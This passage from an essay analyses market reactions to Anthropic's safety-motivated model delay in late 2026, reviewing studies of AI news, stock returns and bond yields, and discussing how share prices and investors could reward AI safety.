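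A third possibility is that investors concluded Anthropic had a strong unreleased model, since a company that is ahead can wait with less risk. They got more direct evidence of this the same day, when Anthropic published its cryptography results. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found a new attack on a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The news seems to have affected other shares too, as 정 mentions it in explaining why the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose 11.9% and 10.1%. It could also explain part of Anthropic's 7% rise at the opening, since rumours of a breakthrough had circulated over the weekend, according to Nolan.

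The shares may also have just been recovering. 정 mentions buyers looking for a bargain after the price fell below $83. The shares had risen 11% on the previous trading day, before Amodei announced anything, and other AI shares were also regaining ground. Anthropic's shares had also moved sharply before without an obvious cause. On 24 November they fell by as much as 13% during the day, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reports that the reason was not immediately clear.

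Few of Anthropic's shares were available to buy, which can make price changes larger. The company had sold about 980 million shares to the public, and most of the rest belonged to founders, staff and earlier investors, who usually cannot sell until some months after a listing. On 30 November investors traded 335.5 million shares, equal to about a third of those sold in the listing. This was 2.3 times the previous trading day's volume, but the comparison exaggerates the increase because American exchanges close early on the Friday after Thanksgiving.

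Minute-by-minute trading data could separate some of these causes. If the price jumped within minutes of Amodei's essay and again when the cryptography papers appeared, researchers could estimate the two effects separately. They still couldn't separate the effect of the delay from that of the proposed laws, because investors read about both in the same essay.

### A fictional pause

Eight months earlier, in April 2026, a fictional news report posted online had described a much worse reaction. In *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, Anthropic stops training new models indefinitely because its safety techniques no longer work well enough. Trading in its private shares freezes, and analysts expect them to lose 50% to 70% of their value, or $150 billion to $250 billion, when trading resumes. Nvidia falls 8.3%, and AI-related companies together lose more than $800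 billion.

These numbers are invented and were not a forecast, so the real rise in November doesn't refute them. The two announcements also differ in ways that should matter to investors. The fictional pause has no end date and follows evidence that the company can't control its latest model, whereas the real delay was to last at least six weeks and wasn't prompted by an incident. An analyst in the story says investors fear that other labs will stop too. One reader of the story objected that Anthropic would pause only if something specific had frightened it, and would want to show other researchers compelling evidence. Investors would then have to judge that evidence as well as the lost time, and the events of 30 November don't show how they would do so.

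### Studies of many companies

Researchers can reduce the effect of one day's random price movements by studying many companies or many announcements. Three recent studies do this for AI news, but none tests how investors react when a lab chooses to be careful.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) examines whether shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks earn different returns from other shares. Investors should demand a higher average return for bearing a risk that they dislike and can't avoid by owning shares in many companies. Shen collected 7,787 articles about AI risks that *The Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2025, used software to sort them into recurring topics, and matched the topics to standard categories of AI risk. Shen then measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in the news.

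Only one category, misinformation, reliably predicted returns. A portfolio that bought the shares most sensitive to this coverage and sold the least sensitive earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than standard models of risk predict, or about 6% to 7% a year. The label is misleading, because the coverage peaked mostly with news about AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen thinks this news made future policy clearer. On that reading, the sensitive shares do badly when policy is uncertain, so investors want extra returns for holding them.

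If Shen is right, investors in some companies may welcome clear rules on AI, which makes it more plausible that Amodei's proposals affected share prices. But the study can't show how investors react to news about the safety of AI systems themselves, because none of the topics produced a usable measure of safety risk, one of the standard categories. Shen had expected this risk to matter less to markets, since most failures so far have affected particular systems and their users rather than the whole economy.

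Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, compared stock returns with growth in AI use rather than with news. Their data covered 380 trillion tokens that OpenRouter customers bought between January 2024 and April 2026, about 2% of the world's recent use. They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index and measured how closely each company's shares followed it. Shares in the fifth of companies that followed the index most closely returned 0.604 percentage points a week more than shares in the fifth that followed it least. That gap would compound to about 37% over a year, which is very unlikely to last. Borri and colleagues caution that their data cover an early, fast-moving period.

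They also ran an event study of new models. In the five days around a release by a leading lab, the most exposed companies' stocks beat those of the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after allowing for other known influences on returns. Releases by other labs had weaker effects. This suggests that progress at the frontier is good news for some companies that use AI, so a long delay could be bad news. However, the study didn't examine any delays, and investors might react differently to a model that arrives six weeks late than to one that never arrives. It also measures the effect on other companies, not on the lab itself, which could lose customers and its lead by delaying a model.

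Unlike share prices, bond prices could in principle reveal whether investors expect AI to have extreme effects. People who expect AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich have less reason to save, so they should require higher interest rates before they lend. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied bond yields around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025. There were 24 closed models, which customers can use only through the lab or its partners, and 23 open models, whose weights anyone can download. Björkegren estimated the average daily change in yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, relative to the general trend. When two releases were close together, Björkegren attributed each day's change to both, assuming that their effects add up.

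Björkegren found that yields on long-term government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed AI models and rose by about the same amount around releases of open ones. Andrews and Farboodi had earlier studied mostly closed models and found only falls, which they estimated at 1.5 percentage points in total for releases in 2023 and 2024. With open models included, Björkegren found a total effect close to zero. The results for technology shares were too noisy to interpret with confidence.

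If bond yields reflect fears of catastrophe, credible news that the whole industry would slow down might lower them. AP reported that the yield on ten-year American government bonds was 4.94% on 30 November, unchanged from the previous trading day. This would make sense if a six-week delay at one lab hardly changes the long-run danger, but expectations about the central bank's interest rates also affect yields and could have hidden a small effect. The opposite movements around open and closed releases also have several possible explanations, such as different expectations about who will profit from AI. Björkegren did not study safety announcements, and doing so would require many of them on days without other important news.

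### How a share price affects a lab's resources

A higher share price doesn't by itself give a company any money. Anthropic received $83, less fees, for each share it sold in the listing, and when investors later trade those shares at $106, the gain goes to the investors. The price affects the company's resources indirectly.

The share price matters most when the company sells more shares. To raise another $50 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 544 million shares at $91.88 but only 470 million at $106.45. Existing shareholders would keep the difference, about 0.6% of the company. Alternatively, Anthropic could sell all 544 million shares at the higher price and buy more chips with the extra money.

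Share prices also affect pay. If a lab promises a new researcher $1 million in shares, it can give fewer shares when the price is high. Current staff may also be more willing to stay for the shares they haven't yet received, although some may decide they have enough money to leave. When the price falls, the lab has to give new hires more shares, its staff may be less willing to stay, and rivals can recruit them for less money. At OpenAI in 2023, many employees had a share sale at stake when they threatened to follow Altman out of the company.

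Lenders also look at the share price, because a company with valuable shares can sell some to repay its debts. If a higher share price led lenders to charge a lab 0.25 percentage points less on $50 billion of debt, the lab would save $125 million a year. That is small compared with the price of a large data centre, but it could matter more to a lab that lenders already consider risky.

One day's price change makes little difference to Anthropic now. Its cash and the money from its share sales are more than three times its contractual commitments for the year to September 2027, so it has no urgent need to sell shares or borrow at whatever price the market offers. A lasting change would matter more, because its long-term commitments far exceed its cash and its revenue may not grow fast enough to cover the rest.

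Founder control further weakens the pressure. In an ordinary company, if the share price is low, a buyer can take over and replace the managers, or shareholders can vote them out. Anthropic's founders control most of the ordinary votes, so they could keep delaying models even if investors disliked it. They still have reasons to care about the price, because they own many shares and need to retain staff who own shares too.

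Anthropic's price can also affect other labs. Inquisitr notes that a prolonged slump could hurt private start-ups, since investors use listed companies as a guide to what similar businesses are worth. If a safety announcement raises Anthropic's price for long enough, rivals, including less careful ones, might also find it easier to raise money.

### Using investors to reward safety

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, audits, procurement rules and investors' own checks can connect AI risks to financial risk. If companies had to disclose their risks in a standard form, investors and insurers could compare companies and charge careless ones more for capital and insurance. They present these tools as an addition to regulation because they don't think markets alone can protect society.

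Regular disclosures would help investors, who find AI risks hard to judge, and would give economists more events to study than one announcement on a day full of other news. But better information doesn't make investors care about harm to other people. Suppose a lab worth $1.4 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion a year, but shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is $14 billion a year, less than 3% of the total.

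Pension funds and others with shares across the whole economy have more to lose from a disaster than a lab's other investors do. Liability rules and compulsory insurance could give those other investors a reason to care about the risk, because the lab would pay for more of it before any disaster happened. Both measures depend on governments and on insurers' ability to estimate the risk, so investors would be responding to a price partly set by governments and insurers.

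Investors who reward safety delays could also encourage labs to make empty announcements. If shares reliably rose whenever a lab delayed a model for safety, managers could present an ordinary technical delay as a safety decision. Investors would need an auditor to check whether the model had been ready to train and what the lab did with its chips during the delay.
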